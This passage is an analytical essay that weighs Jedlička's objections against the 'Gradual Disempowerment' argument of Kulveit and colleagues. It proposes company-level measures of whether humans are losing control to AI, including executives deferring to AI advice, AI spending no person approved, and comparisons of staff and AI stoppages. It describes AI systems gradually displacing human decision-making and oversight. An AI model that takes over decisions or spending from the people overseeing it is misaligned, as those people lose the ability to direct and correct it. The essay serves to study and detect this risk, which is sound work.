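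The workplace record considerably strengthens Jedlička's case. The Watertown strike led to decades of congressional restrictions, UPS drivers limited the use of tracking data, and European courts and regulators have acted against Uber. These cases count against a strong version of the premise that losses in one area spread to the others, since the state restrained companies. But the state often acted slowly, as it did with European enforcement and legislation. The record contains little evidence about culture, apart from findings such as Burawoy's that workers can come to accept rules by playing along with them.

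*Gradual Disempowerment* came out more than a year before Jedlička's paper but contains the beginnings of a reply to it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans might not manage to notice what was happening and coordinate. Companies that profit from replacing people can use their wealth to influence law and public opinion. Countries that restrict AI may fall behind those that don't, and companies have more reason to evade rules that cost them a lot of money. A government threatened by protests could use AI to predict them and shut them down. Jedlička knows this last argument but thinks it deals with conflict too briefly.

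Kulveit and colleagues propose many ways to intervene, so they don't assume that everybody will be passive. Their better reply is that resistance has often worked because somebody needed the people who resisted, as the army needed its moulders and UPS needs its drivers. A strike by workers whom AI has already replaced would put no such pressure on a company. The Luddites and the farm labourers had little lasting direct effect, as Jedlička accepts.

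This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because people can vote without having a job and can organise before they lose one. A call-centre union that negotiates staffing levels while its members answer every call is in a far stronger position than one that starts after a chatbot can handle the calls without them. Slow change makes early resistance harder, because when an employer cuts jobs by leaving vacancies unfilled, there is no mass layoff to protest against. Jedlička concedes that disempowerment could proceed gradually for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen those already in power.

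### What a company could measure

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators that would show whether human influence is falling. Most, such as labour's share of national income or the complexity of new laws, apply to whole countries. A company could measure similar things on a smaller scale.

| Indicator that Kulveit and colleagues propose | A version for one company | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
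| Labour's and AI's shares of national income | Pay as a share of the value the company adds, with spending on AI listed separately | Pay's share falls while AI's rises |
| Share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes | How often executives give up their own decision after seeing the AI's advice | They almost always do |
| AI spending without supervision | Share of spending that no person approved beforehand | It spreads to contracts that are hard to cancel |
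| Share of widely read or watched content that people create | Share of reports to executives that staff wrote from their own observations | Executives read only what AI has summarised |
| Complexity of legislation | How often managers correctly predict what the system will do in test cases | Predictions become less accurate |
| Effectiveness of democratic procedures | Share of workers' objections that change a rule, as well as a single case | Objections stop changing rules |

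Measuring who makes the major decisions would require executives to record their own choice before seeing the AI's. Suppose they do this for 100 decisions and differ from the AI on 20. If they then switch to its advice in 19 of the 20, the AI is making most of the decisions where the outcome depends on who decides. Counting approvals would show 99 agreements out of 100, but not that the executives had reached only 80 of them independently.

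The argument depends on how much an institution needs people, but nothing on the list measures this directly. A company could estimate it by comparing what it loses when staff stop work with what it loses when the AI stops. Strikes and outages provide some of the data, and a planned test at one site could provide more. For example, a warehouse might lose 90% of its output without staff and 30% without AI. If the figures five years later were 25% and 95%, the staff would have lost most of their leverage, even if their pay and satisfaction had risen.

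The company should report the results separately for workers, supervisors and executives. If workers' objections no longer change any rules, but executives can still predict the system, redirect it and run the business without it, power has become concentrated in the executives. If executives also fail the prediction test, nearly always give up their own decisions and can't operate for a day without AI, humans at every level have lost control of the company.

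Some of these measures are easy to misread. The share that goes to pay can fall because a company outsources its cleaning, and executives may follow AI's advice because the advice is good. The prediction test and the effects of a stoppage are more informative, because a company can't improve either result just by adding a human signature.
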